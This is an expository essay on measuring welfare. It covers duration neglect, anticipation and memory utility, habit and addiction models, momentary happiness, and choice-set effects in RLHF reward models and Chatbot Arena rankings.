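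An ending can be meaningful because it settles how something turned out. Someone who cares more about saying goodbye to a friend than about an ordinary afternoon together is not obviously making a mistake. It is much harder to find that kind of meaning in the last half minute of a cold-water trial, when the water is slightly warmer.

Caring about endings does not explain duration neglect, either. A person could count the pain of every moment and still add a bonus for a mild ending. In the cold-water example, she would choose the long trial if that bonus outweighed the extra 3.5 units of pain. But if the water stayed at 15 °C for another hour, the extra pain would soon outweigh any reasonable bonus, and she would refuse. Under the peak–end rule, the extra hour makes no difference because the peak and the end are unchanged, but few people would, on reflection, defend ignoring an hour of pain.

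A different defence is that the remembered episode guides later choices. A patient who remembers a colonoscopy as bearable may return for the one that finds a cancer early, which would easily justify three minutes of mild discomfort. This defence accepts that more pain is worse in itself but holds that a later benefit can outweigh it. *More pain or less?* (Broome, 1996) examines the moral problem this creates for doctors, who can sometimes prolong a patient's pain so that the patient judges the whole episode less bad. Kahneman thought it safe to assume that few patients would agree to pain only to improve a future memory. They might agree for the sake of their health, but the benefit in the trial was small and uncertain. The health defence does not apply to people choosing between two cold-water trials, because they have no future screening to protect.

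The hardest objection to dismiss is that welfare has something to do with what people want, and most of the participants wanted the longer trial. Kahneman came to take this seriously, arguing in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that a theory of well-being can ignore neither what people want nor how they feel as they live. *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility* (Mitrouchev, 2023) discusses the more radical option of basing the theory of experienced utility on remembered utility instead of moment utility. The longer trial would then be better, almost by definition, for anyone who remembers it as less bad.

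But remembered utility cannot be the whole of welfare. If only memories counted, the faulty toaster would do no harm to the man with amnesia, and a doctor could make any operation harmless by giving the patient a drug to erase the memory of it. The appeal to what people want is also less decisive than it seems, because the same people generally want unpleasant experiences to be short. Fredrickson and Kahneman point out that people commonly measure the severity of childbirth, hospital stays and prison sentences by how long they last. A participant who chooses the longer trial may therefore be acting against another preference she holds.

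### Telling an error from a preference

One way to separate the two explanations is to show people the moment-by-moment record of what they experienced. People who chose the longer trial because they really prefer mild endings should still choose it after seeing the record, while people who chose it because they forgot or didn't think about time should change their minds.

Much of the evidence suggests that these judgements are mistaken, starting with people's rejection of the longer pain profile in direct comparisons. Liersch and McKenzie (2009) found that presenting experiences as graphs could reduce or eliminate duration neglect. Garbinsky, Morewedge and Shiv (2014) found that the extra weight people give to endings could also be removed. People who had eaten a portion of crisps remembered the last one better than the first, and their overall rating depended more on the last. But when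 the researchers reminded them how they had rated the first, it counted as much as the last. They had apparently given the ending extra weight because they remembered it better, not because they thought it more important.

Information alone is not always enough, however. Varey and Kahneman's participants had the full series of ratings in front of them, so a failure of memory cannot explain why they still judged 2, 5, 8, 4 to be less bad than 2, 5, 8. They may have averaged the numbers because that is an easy way to summarise a list. The extra five minutes are hard to miss in a direct comparison or on a graph where one line is visibly longer. A defender of the original judgement could object that these displays draw too much attention to time, just as memory draws too little.

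Another approach is to set the goal for participants, so that differences in values cannot explain the result. Fredrickson and Kahneman came close to this in a second study, in which 96 students ranked the unpleasant film clips for a new videotape meant to cause other viewers as little overall unpleasantness as possible. Based on the average readings from the first study, every long clip caused more total displeasure than any short one. Ranking by totals would have put the average long clip and the average short clip at least three places apart out of eight. The actual gap was about one place among students who knew about the task while they watched, and half a place among those who ranked the clips from memory. Unless the students understood "overall" to mean an average, they failed at a task whose aim they had accepted.

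Another test is to vary the length of the mild ending. Someone who values a gentle finish should accept a few extra minutes of discomfort for it but refuse an extra hour, and the point where she switches would indicate how much the finish is worth to her. Someone who is neglecting duration would have no switching point until an experimenter made her think about the time. Researchers could also repeat the question a week later, with both records in front of people, and ask whether they consider their first answer a mistake.

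Redelmeier and colleagues could not ask their colonoscopy patients which procedure they wanted without telling them about the treatment, but a doctor could ask a new patient. The doctor could show her the two pain profiles and explain that people who have the longer procedure tend to remember it as less unpleasant and may be more willing to return. If she understands this and chooses the longer procedure, she is not mistaken about how much the extra minutes will hurt.

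## The pleasure and pain of remembering and anticipating

Memory utility is the pleasure or pain a person feels while remembering, and anticipatory utility is what she feels while expecting something. Neither has to agree with her verdict on the experience. A patient can judge her procedure bearable without feeling anything in particular, but if she lies awake going over the worst minute, she is in pain again. The walker may rate the bus ride as the worst part of her trip and still enjoy telling the story every Christmas.

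The Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons listed memory, present sensation and anticipation as the three sources of pleasure and pain. He thought anticipation was the most important for economics, because people work hard to build up stocks of goods for future use.

Remembering or anticipating an event can affect how people feel now in two ways. A couple looking at their honeymoon photographs on an ordinary wet Tuesday may enjoy reliving the trip, but they may also feel worse when they compare it with their day. Reliving a bad event hurts, but comparing it with the present may bring relief. The couple have these feelings on the Tuesday, so the feelings count towards that day's moment utility.

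### Savouring and dread

For *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, Loewenstein asked 30 undergraduates how much they would pay now to gain $4, avoid losing $4 or $1,000, avoid a non-lethal electric shock, and get a kiss from a film star of their choice. They were to assume that each event was certain to happen, either immediately or after a set delay. The table shows their average answers as multiples of what they would pay with no delay.

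| Delay | Getting the kiss | Avoiding the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 1 day | 1.59 | 0.99 |
| 3 days | 1.78 | 1.01 |
| 1 year | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 10 years | 0.64 | 1.84 |

Under discounted utility, every number should be below 1 and fall as the delay grows. The answers about money followed that pattern. But the students valued the kiss most when it was three days away, and they would pay nearly twice as much to avoid a shock in ten years as to avoid an immediate one.

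The peak at three days is weak evidence by itself because the kiss was hypothetical and the standard error, a measure of how much the average could vary by chance, is 0.49. Loewenstein cites studies with real shocks that had similar results, and he found the same pattern with a duller task. He asked 37 people what immediate payment they would want for cleaning 100 hamster cages. On average they wanted $30 to do it in the coming week and $37 to do it a year later, and only two asked for less when the job was a year away.

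In Loewenstein's model, the value of a future pleasure is the discounted total of the savouring beforehand and the pleasure itself. Savouring grows as the event approaches. Its strength depends on α, how vividly the person can imagine the event, and on δ, how quickly savouring weakens with distance. The ordinary discount rate is r. If the pleasure lasts for a time L, a short postponement is worthwhile when

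(α/δ)(1 − e^(−δL)) > 1 − e^(−rL)

The left side is the gain from savouring, and the right side is the cost of waiting. The condition reduces to α > r for a very brief pleasure and to α > δ for a permanent one. Loewenstein assumes that δ is larger than r, so someone whose α lies between them will postpone a kiss but not a move to a nicer house.

The same reasoning explains why people want to get a brief pain over with but would put off losing a leg for as long as possible. It also fits how people delay going to the dentist for months, but ask for the first available appointment when a reminder arrives and they have to choose a date.

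### Plans that undo themselves

Bushong (2025), in *Behavioral Economics*, a set of university lectures, gives a simpler version in which people savour an event only on the day before. Suppose a kiss is worth 1, looking forward to it is worth 0.3, and the daily discount factor is 0.9. A kiss today is worth 1, a kiss tomorrow is worth 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2, and a kiss the day after is worth 1.08. A woman choosing between these days plans the kiss for tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, she faces the same choice and postpones it again, so she never gets the kiss, even though her preferences never change.

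Loewenstein calls this reverse time inconsistency, and his examples include children who hoard their Halloween sweets until they go stale. He explains that it has limits because a person can savour only what she believes will happen, and she will stop believing her plans after breaking a few of them.

Today's pleasure in anticipating tomorrow's event depends on today's beliefs about it, because the event has not happened yet. *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (Caplin and Leahy, 2001) extended expected utility theory to include the feelings people have before an uncertainty is resolved, and showed that these feelings can make people inconsistent over time. When a person makes a plan, she considers both the waiting and the outcome. When she has to carry it out, the waiting is over and her choice can no longer change how it felt, so she considers only the outcome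 and may rank the same options differently.

Bushong's example is a holiday package that is worth its $10,000 price only if the buyer counts the months of looking forward to it. Say the anticipation is worth $4,000 to her and the holiday itself $7,000. If she can cancel the day before and lose only $50, she will, because a refund of $9,950 is worth more than the holiday. If she foresees this, she can't look forward to the trip, and she doesn't buy it. She does better without the option of a refund, because she then buys the package, enjoys the wait, goes, and ends up $1,000 better off.

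A learner that watched her cancel a refundable trip could correctly infer that the remaining part was worth less to her than the refund, but it would be wrong to conclude that a non-refundable ticket would have made her worse off. Her welfare over the whole period is still a sum of dated experiences, minus the price, but her choice on the last day does not maximise that sum.

Anticipation also affects whether people want information. *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium* (2010) connects such preferences with people's attitudes to disappointment. Suppose a woman has a 50 per cent chance of an untreatable illness, and her dread is 10p², where p is the probability she assigns to having it. Without a test, her dread is 2.5. A test would raise it to 10 or reduce it to 0 with equal probability, for an average of 5. If the result cannot change anything she does, declining the test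 is reasonable. The paper also describes self-fulfilling expectations. If breaking a plan is disappointing, someone who expects to keep it has an extra reason to do so that someone who expects to break it lacks.

### Memorable consumption

Memory is easier to add up. Say the clear day in the hills is worth 10 to the walker as she lives it, and recollecting it gives her 2 × 0.9ᵗ on the tth day afterwards. That is 1.8 on the first day, 1.62 on the second and just under 1 after a week. Over all the later days the total is

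2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 2 × 9 = 18

so the clear day adds 28 to her life, and nearly two thirds of that is memory.

How much the memory adds depends heavily on how quickly it fades. With 0.95 in place of 0.9, it adds 38, and with 0.99 it adds 198. The amount also depends on how much time she has left, since only about 9 of the 18 arrives in the first week. Minardi and Savochkin (2023), in *Time for Memorable Consumption*, note that bad experiences tend to stay in the mind longer than good ones, and that telling a story can strengthen a memory instead of letting it fade. A day worth −10 whose memory starts at the same strength but fades at 0.95 would subtract 48 from the total. It would cancel out the clear day as lived, but over a lifetime it would subtract more than the clear day adds.

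Adding up the walker's experienced moments gives 28 without any special rule for memory, because her evenings with the photographs are among those moments. Adding up events, each valued as it was lived, gives 10. A simple correction is to credit the event with all the later pleasure, suitably discounted, on the day it happens, as Gilboa, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2016) do to simplify their model in *Memorable Consumption*. The clear day then counts as 28 and the evenings count as nothing extra. Both methods now give the correct total, but anyone who credits the day with 28 and also counts the evenings counts 18 twice.

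The repair yields a simple sum over events only if each event produces the same memories whatever else happens. Gilboa and colleagues think this is often false. They divide goods into ordinary ones, such as groceries, and potentially memorable ones, such as holidays. In their model, a person has a customary level of the memorable good, which moves gradually towards her recent consumption. Consumption creates lasting pleasure only if it exceeds that level by a large enough factor, and the pleasure then fades by a constant proportion each period.

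Suppose a woman's standard of dining is 2, and she remembers a dinner only if its quality is more than 1.5 times her standard. After each period, her new standard is the average of the old one and the quality of the latest meal. A dinner of quality 4 is above the threshold of 3, so she will remember it. But it raises her standard to 3 and the threshold to 4.5, so she won't remember an identical dinner in the next period. If she has a plain meal of quality 1 in between, her standard falls back to 2 and she remembers both dinners. No fixed value for each dinner can capture this, because the second is worth more after a plain meal. Her welfare is still a sum over the moments she experiences, but we can't calculate it by valuing each event separately and adding up the values.

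Gilboa and colleagues use the model to explain why a young couple might spend a quarter of their annual income on a wedding. In the usual model, people with steady incomes spread their spending evenly. But if people remember only what is exceptional, it makes sense to save up and occasionally spend a lot. A television, by contrast, is just as useful if it replaces an identical one that broke last week.

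Memory of this kind doesn't cause the inconsistency that savouring does. The couple will get the same pleasure from remembering their honeymoon whichever holiday they choose next, so it doesn't affect how the options compare. The memories that their choice will create are all still in the future, so they can take these into account when choosing.

An observer who ignores memory and anticipation will misjudge how much people care about the future, though the two omissions cause opposite errors. Gilboa and colleagues point out that spending on a holiday is a little like saving, because it provides pleasure later. An observer who sees only the spending will think the holidaymaker more impatient than she is. Loewenstein argues that savouring and dread make delayed events weigh more in people's choices, so an observer who leaves them out will think people more patient than they are. A system that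 infers a discount factor from behaviour could make either mistake. The effect on estimates of welfare may be large. Hai, Krueger and Postlewaite calculated that uneven household spending caused by income shocks led to a welfare loss of 20.4 percentage points when they ignored memorable goods and 12.3 when they included them.

Minardi and Savochkin give a more general formula. The value of a sequence of consumption f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on is

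V = Σ βᵗ [u(fₜ) + M(fₜ₋₁, …, f₀)]

where u is the pleasure of present consumption, M is the pleasure or pain of recollecting everything before it, and β is a discount factor. They prove that under their axioms a person's choices reveal the two parts separately, so nobody has to decide in advance which goods are memorable. Their memories begin to pay in the following period, as the walker's do. Gilboa and colleagues start the flow in the period of the event itself, which would raise her 18 to 20.

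But memory can't explain every influence of the past. Minardi and Savochkin repeat an example from the economist Mark Machina about a mother with one treat to give. She doesn't mind which of her two children gets it, unless her son had one yesterday, in which case she prefers to give it to her daughter. Her reason is fairness, which doesn't depend on anybody enjoying the memory of yesterday's treat.

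### Erased holidays and false memories

"We actually don't choose between experiences, we choose between memories of experiences," Kahneman said in 2010. He also asked whether you would still choose the same next holiday if you knew that at the end of it you would lose all your photographs and take a drug that erased the trip from your memory.

Someone who says she wouldn't bother to go on a holiday she will forget may still count every moment of it in full. Suppose the holiday is worth 10 as she lives it and 18 in recollection, and going means giving up other pleasures worth 15. Then it is worth going only if she will remember it. A better test would let her choose, without giving anything up, between a week in the hills and a week in a waiting room, both of which she will forget. If she prefers the hills, the hours themselves matter to her. Minardi and Savochkin quote Kahneman's remark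 at the head of their paper, but their formula is less radical than the remark, because erasing the memory removes M and leaves u in place. Any anticipation beforehand would also count. An observer who had credited the holiday with 28 in advance would have to subtract 18 once the memory was erased.

In the reverse case, a man fondly remembers an afternoon at the seaside with his grandfather that never took place. Suppose the memory is worth 18 to him, the same as the walker's is to her. If welfare consists of experience, the memory raises his welfare by 18. This can't double-count the event, because there was no event. But an observer who assigned the value of memories to the events remembered couldn't count the 18, and one who assumed that every remembered event had happened would credit him with an extra 10 for the afternoon itself.

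Many people will feel that this pleasure should count for less, or not at all. But if a woman spent a week terrified that a lump was cancer and then learned that it was harmless, it would be callous to tell her that the week didn't matter because she was wrong. If her dread counts despite being mistaken, his pleasure should count too, at least as an experience.

The remaining worry is about truth. The man might say that he would rather have no memory of his grandfather than a false one, even if he never found out. He would then value the same pleasant moment differently depending on whether the afternoon took place. Measuring how he feels can't reveal this history-dependent preference, because the moment feels the same either way. A machine that maximised the sum of felt moments would treat an invented memory as equal to a real one, despite his wish.

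False expectations also carry a practical danger because people act on them. Bushong describes a man who enjoys looking forward to a prosperous old age and so persuades himself that he is richer than he is, and refers to work on such beliefs by the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker (2005). The man gains pleasure now but saves too little. If the belief gives him 1 unit of pleasure a year for 20 years and then lowers his welfare by 3 units a year through 15 years of retirement, he loses 25 units overall. If his pension is compulsory and the belief does not change how much he saves, he gains 20 units, less any disappointment he feels at the end. This calculation counts the pleasure of hope once, when he feels it, and counts any later poverty or disappointment when it occurs.

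Bushong also shows why theories of chosen beliefs need some limit on what people can believe. Without one, the man could choose to believe that a wonderful afterlife awaits everyone who saves exactly the right amount, and enjoy both the hope and the pension. If only his feelings count, an adviser has no reason to correct him. A person who wants to know her true situation would object because, like the man who wants only true memories, she cares about something other than how the moments feel.

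### What the remembering self may be judging

In *Human Compatible*, Russell suggests that the remembering self may judge an experience partly by its effect on future memories. A woman who calls her wedding the best day of her life may be considering the decades over which she will look back on it. Her verdict would then cover more of her welfare than a complete record of her feelings that day.

The suggestion could make duration neglect look less foolish. Minardi and Savochkin show that M can follow the peak–end rule. If memory works that way, a person who ignores duration correctly forecasts her memory utility. But she still leaves out the utility she gets during the experience, which matters more the larger it is relative to her memory utility. For a wedding, the memories could easily be worth more than the experience.

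Probably few people will dwell on a minute in cold water enough for their memories of it to outweigh the longer trial's extra pain. An experimenter could test Russell's idea by asking people to choose between two experiences that they will certainly forget. If their preference for a mild ending is a concern about future memories, it should disappear.

The suggestion also affects how a designer should use people's ratings. If the walker gives her trip 8 out of 10 and that rating already includes the years of photographs and stories, adding a separate term for memory would count them twice. If her rating covers only the three days, the photographs and stories would be left out without that term. The designer can't tell from the 8 which she meant, so he or she has to ask her.

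## Habit, adaptation and context

Past events can change what something is worth now even if nobody remembers them. The walker enjoys her hot bath more after a wet day because she is cold, whether or not she thinks about the rain. The other options available can matter too. A mountain hut at £40 may look expensive beside one at £25 and reasonable beside one at £60.

### Habit

In the simplest model of habit, a person enjoys only the part of her consumption that exceeds what she is used to:

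uₜ = v(cₜ − a·cₜ₋₁)

Here cₜ is her consumption in period t, a is the fraction of the previous period's consumption that she has come to take for granted, and v converts the rest of her current consumption into utility. Pollak's *Habit Formation and Dynamic Demand Functions* (1970) is an early source for such models. Three years later, Harl Ryder and Geoffrey Heal replaced the previous period's consumption with a weighted average of all past consumption, in which older consumption counts for less.

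Suppose v is the square root, a is one half, and a woman starts with no habit. She can have 4 units on each of three days, or 2, then 4, then 6. If habit had no effect, the steady plan would be worth more, 6.00 against 5.86, because each extra unit in a day adds less than the one before. With habit, 2 of her 4 units are offset on the second and third days of the steady plan, so its total falls to √4 + √2 + √2 = 4.83. The rising plan is then worth more, at √2 + √3 + √4 = 5.15.

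If a fourth day, the same under both plans, brings 6 units, the rising plan is still better, by 6.88 to 6.83. If it brings only 4, the steady plan is better, by 6.24 to 6.15, because someone who has just had 6 units takes 3 of the 4 for granted. Her preference between the plans depends on what she gets on a day they share, so her preferences are not separable over time. A system that planned only three days ahead would choose the rising plan even when the fourth day made it the worse choice.

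*An Optimising Model for Monetary Policy Analysis* (1998), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, uses a version in which the strength of habit can be adjusted. At a strength of 0, past consumption has no effect. At 1, only consumption relative to past consumption matters, so a woman who has always had twice as much as her neighbour is no better off than the neighbour. Few people would accept this about food or medicine, but it is more plausible for the size of a television.

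If habit really makes her enjoy her fourth dinner less, an accurate sum of her experiences has to include that loss. She makes a mistake only if she fails to foresee it, for example by choosing 6 units on the third day without realising how 4 will feel on the fourth.

### Addiction and satiation

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, summarise the past in a single stock, S. Consumption adds to the stock, and the stock fades at a constant rate δ:

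rate of change of S = c − δS

A person's utility at each moment depends on her current consumption of a good, c, and her stock of past consumption, S. A larger stock makes her worse off if the good is harmful, as cigarettes are, and better off if it is beneficial. Becker and Murphy also apply the theory to work, music, jogging and religion. They note that utility is separable over time as a function of consumption and the stock together, but not as a function of consumption alone.

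Past consumption can affect both how much someone enjoys a given amount and how much she would gain from a little more. These effects need not go in the same direction. The table uses the square-root example for a woman who has 4 units today. In the last three rows she also had 4 yesterday.

| Effect of yesterday's consumption | Enjoyment of today's 4 units | Gain from a fifth unit |
|---|---|---|
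| None | 2.00 | 0.24 |
| Habit: she takes 2 units for granted | 1.41 | 0.32 |
| Satiation: she is still full from 2 units | 1.04 | 0.20 |
| Acquired taste: everything is a quarter better | 2.50 | 0.30 |

Satiation means that earlier consumption has already met part of a need. In this example, 2 units from earlier consumption still count, so today's 4 units add √6 − √2 to her enjoyment. Habit and satiation both reduce her enjoyment, but habit makes her want more while satiation makes her want less. A system that recorded only falling enjoyment could not tell whether to offer her a larger dinner or skip a night.

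Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more later. In a simplified version of their model, with the interest rate equal to her discount rate, this happens when

(σ + 2δ)·α_cs > −α_ss

The coefficient α_cs measures how much a larger stock raises the gain from further consumption, −α_ss measures how quickly the marginal harm from the stock rises as it grows, and σ is the discount rate. Suppose α_cs is 1, −α_ss is 0.5 and a fifth of the stock fades each year. For someone who discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, the left side is 0.45, below the 0.5 needed for addiction. For someone with the same tastes who discounts at 20 per cent, it is 0.60, which is enough. A learner that saw the second person smoke and the first abstain might wrongly conclude that only the smoker likes cigarettes.

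When the addictive effect is strong, people with the same preferences and discount rates can behave in opposite ways, depending on whether their stock of past consumption starts above or below a threshold. Those who start below it drift towards abstention, while those who start above it consume more and more, often until they settle at a high level. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why relatively few people smoke regularly but lightly.

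The word "rational" in their title means only that the person follows a consistent plan to maximise utility. They acknowledge that this is a weak concept, which allows her to discount the future as heavily as she likes, or even ignore it entirely. The theory can therefore explain a smoker's purchases without giving any reason to think that smoking is good for her over her whole life. It also allows people to spend money on reducing the stock. If a smoker pays for a course to help her stop, a learner should count that as evidence about her preferences, along with the cigarettes she buys.

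### Reference points and momentary happiness

A person experiences an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, which can be the level she is used to, what other people have, or what she expected. *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006), by the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, bases the reference point on her recent expectations. Her utility in the model is the ordinary value of the outcome plus a term for the gain or loss relative to those expectations, and a loss typically counts for more than an equal gain.

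Suppose each pound of a bonus adds one point to how someone feels, each pound above what they expected adds another half point, and each pound below subtracts one point. A woman who expected no bonus and receives £300 scores 300 + 150 = 450. Her colleague, who expected £1,000 and receives £500, scores 500 − 500 = 0, so he feels worse than she does even though his bonus is £200 larger.

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, measured how expectations affect mood. They asked 26 people in a brain scanner to choose repeatedly between a certain amount of money and a gamble, with prizes of up to £3. After every two or three choices, the participants moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. The following equation fitted their answers:

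Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁Σγ^(t−j)CRⱼ + w₂Σγ^(t−j)EVⱼ + w₃Σγ^(t−j)RPEⱼ

The sums run over trials j up to the present one, t. CR is a certain (guaranteed) reward the person chose, and EV is the average payoff of a gamble she chose. RPE, the reward prediction error, is what the gamble paid minus that average. The weights w differ from person to person. The forgetting factor γ reduces the effect of older trials and is not the discount factor of reinforcement learning. γ averaged 0.61, so winning £1 five trials ago had 8 per cent as much effect as winning it just now.

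All three kinds of event raised happiness, and prediction errors had a larger weight than expected values. Since RPE is the reward minus the expected value, a gamble that pays R contributes w₃R − (w₃ − w₂)EV, so the same prize brings less happiness if the person expected more. With weights of 4 for expected value and 8 for prediction error, winning £1 adds 6 points if the gamble's expected value was 50 pence, but only 4.4 if it was 90 pence.

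Over 150 trials, the participants' money grew from £20 to £28.51 on average, but their happiness did not rise. It started at 60 on a 100-point scale and ended at 54, a difference that could be due to chance. The equation explained about 47 per cent of the variation in a typical person's ratings. Rutledge and colleagues found the same pattern of weights in two more laboratory groups, of 22 and 21 people, and among 18,420 people who played a short version on their phones. The group of 22 could always see their earnings, so uncertainty about earnings does not explain the result. The preregistered replication in *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (Vanhasbroeck and colleagues, 2021) mostly confirmed the findings.

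Momentary happiness in this equation depends on past events, but total happiness can still be a sum over events. Each event adds its weight now, 0.61 times as much on the next trial, and so on. If the session continues long enough, the total is about 2.6 times the event's first effect. The experimenters told participants what each gamble could pay, so an earlier win did not change the expected value of a later one. Outside the laboratory, people learn from past outcomes what to expect. A good year then raises the standard for the next, and the value of each event depends on those before it. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that this updating could produce the "hedonic treadmill", the tendency to return to a usual level of happiness after a lasting change in circumstances.

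Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, used a task in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. Participants' happiness tracked surprises about probability, which helped them learn what to choose, but not surprises about size. Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016), in *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, found that participants were less happy on average when they and a partner received unequal outcomes, whichever of them did better.

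Mood during a gambling task is also a narrow measure of welfare. If a woman stops noticing that her new flat is warm, her answer to "How happy are you right now?" may return to its old level, even though she still sleeps better and prefers the flat. A system that relied on that answer would wrongly conclude that the heating no longer benefits her.

### Why adaptation might help a learner

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked why people adapt and compare at all, since both can make them miserable. They simulated reinforcement-learning programs that trained on this reward:

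f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

The first term is the objective reward r, which the designer wants the program to collect. The second compares r with Q, the program's current estimate of what the action is worth, and the third compares r with a fixed aspiration level ρ. Dubey and colleagues treat f as a rough counterpart of happiness but acknowledge that this is simplistic.

In one test, a program had 2,500 steps to find a food square on a 7 × 7 grid and stay there, earning 1 for each step on the square. Programs trained on this objective reward averaged 1,322, and programs trained only on how the reward compared with an aspiration level averaged 2,097. With an aspiration level of 0.95, an empty square scores −0.95, while a square the program has never visited still has an estimated value of 0. The program therefore moves on to new squares instead of returning to old ones.

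Expectations helped when the food moved every 1,250 steps. Over 5,000 steps, the objective reward led to an average of 840, comparison alone to 2,669, and comparison combined with expectations to 2,846. The results differ because each program assigns a different value to a square that has always provided food. In a smaller example, that value settles at 100 under the objective reward, at 5 with comparison and at about 1 with both. A higher value takes much longer to fall after the food has gone, and the program stays where it is until that happens.

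These gains depend on careful tuning. Dubey and colleagues searched for the best weights and aspiration level separately for each environment. The programs also used a simple learning method that explores mostly at random. On a larger grid, where food was harder to reach, comparison alone sometimes made a program avoid the food, because reaching it sent the program back to squares it had learned to value very negatively. Adding expectations prevented this.

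Subtracting a fixed aspiration level ρ at every step lowers the totals of all histories of equal length by the same amount, so it cannot change which history has the larger total. It helps the program search, but a program that already had a complete model of the grid would not need it. The comparison with Q can affect histories of equal length differently, because Q depends on what the program has already experienced.

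The simulation does not show that human dissatisfaction is merely a tool, which a machine should ignore in favour of some objective reward. The simulation's designer chose food as the goal, but a person has no designer whose goals she must adopt. Even if comparison evolved because it helped her ancestors find food, her disappointment is still unpleasant. Maximising satisfaction is also risky. Dubey and colleagues point out that a program with an aspiration level of −0.1 gets a positive score from every empty square and will probably never find the food. A machine that raised people's satisfaction by lowering their hopes could leave them in a similar position.

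### Choices that depend on the menu

Suppose 100 walkers choose between two huts. The ridge hut costs £40 and has a view rated 8 out of 10, while the valley hut costs £25 and has a view rated 5. Half choose each. The owner of the ridge hut then opens an annex with the same view for £45. Almost nobody should want the annex, since the ridge hut is just as good and cheaper, but adding it may lead more walkers to choose the ridge hut. This is the attraction effect, which Huber and colleagues described in 1982. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) defines it as a choice between two options reversing when a decoy is added that is clearly worse than one of them but not the other.

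In the compromise effect, an option tends to gain customers when a new option makes it the middle choice, even if the new option isn't inferior. For example, if the third hut is a lodge at £60 with a view worth 10, the ridge hut becomes the middle choice. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) traces the effect to work by Itamar Simonson in 1989 and proposes that an AI firm could use it by offering a service with advertisements between a limited free plan and a paid one.

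The Bradley–Terry model covers only pairs. The usual extension to longer menus, the logit model, makes the chance of choosing an option proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(x from menu) = exp(r(x)) / Σ exp(r(y))

The sum runs over every option y on the menu. Dividing the formula for one option by the formula for another cancels the sum, so the odds between them are exp(r(x) − r(y)), whatever else is available. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the walkers split evenly between the two huts, the huts must have equal rewards and must still draw equal numbers after the annex opens. If 60 walkers then choose the ridge hut, 38 the valley hut and 2 the annex, the odds between the two huts are about 1.6 to 1, and no fixed rewards can produce both results.

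Human preferences can violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) even if nobody's ranking depends on which options are offered. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that guesses someone's favourite pet, in a population where half prefer dogs and half prefer cats. If the possible answers are "dog" and "cat", each is chosen half the time. If "feline" is added, the cat lovers split between two words for the same animal, and the shares become 50, 25 and 25 per cent. The logit model predicts a third for each when the three answers have equal rewards.

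This case differs from the attraction effect in the direction of the change. When everyone has a fixed ranking, a new option can take choices from the others, as "feline" does from "cat", but cannot increase any other option's share. If the annex raises the ridge hut's share from 50 to 60 per cent, some walkers must be judging the original huts differently because the annex is there.

### Similar answers in human feedback

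Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose between answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the chatbot to earn high rewards. Xu and colleagues show that this process can go wrong when people choose from more than two answers. GPT-3.5 tends to give concise answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. When people compare one answer from each and a large majority prefers GPT-4's, the reward model correctly scores GPT-4's answers higher. But when they choose from one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, the reward model can score GPT-3.5's answers higher.

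The cause is vote splitting. If 70 per cent of people prefer the informative style, the three GPT-4 answers get about 23 per cent each and the single concise answer gets 30 per cent, so a model that assumes independence treats the concise answer as the most popular. Xu and colleagues consider the problem much less serious when people compare pairs of answers, which is still the most common format.

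A third option can also change the result when people only compare pairs. Suppose 55 per cent of people rank three answers B, R, G, and the other 45 per cent rank them R, G, B. Most people prefer B to R, but R always beats G, while B beats G only 55 per cent of the time. If all pairs are equally common, R wins more comparisons overall, so the Bradley–Terry model gives it the highest score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a reversal of this kind on synthetic data. With two options, training almost always favoured the majority's choice, but adding a third moved almost all the probability to the other of the original two.

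The largest recent test on real votes comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two language models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million of its votes. The site's Bradley–Terry leaderboard gives each language model a single score, s. Bakshi and colleagues add a multiplier k for pairs of related models:

log-odds that i beats j = k(sᵢ − sⱼ)

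For unrelated models, k is 1 by definition. With ties left out, k was estimated at 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes within one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted 70 per cent win rate into 76 per cent. The larger version of Llama 3 beat the smaller in 64.7 per cent of their 7,797 decisive contests, although their results against opponents they had in common implied 60.3 per cent. Newer models a year later showed the same tendency, but the sample was smaller and the estimates were less precise.

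Debreu predicted this kind of failure in 1960, with an example about two recordings of the same piece of music. A listener choosing between them can ignore what they share and decide on a few details, so a recording that is only slightly better wins consistently. Choosing between either recording and a different piece is more a matter of taste. In statistical terms, similar options share much of their random appeal, and the shared part cancels in a comparison. If unrelated models share none of it and the correlation between two related models is ρ, then k is approximately 1/√(1 − ρ). A k of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47. The votes can't show whether this happens in each person's judgement or because voters differ in what they care about.

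The finding is good evidence that one score per model is too simple, but Bakshi and colleagues found that correcting for the distortion barely changed the order of the leaderboard. They also caution that the same distortion in reward models is only a hypothesis, because Arena scores models across many questions, whereas a reward model scores individual answers.

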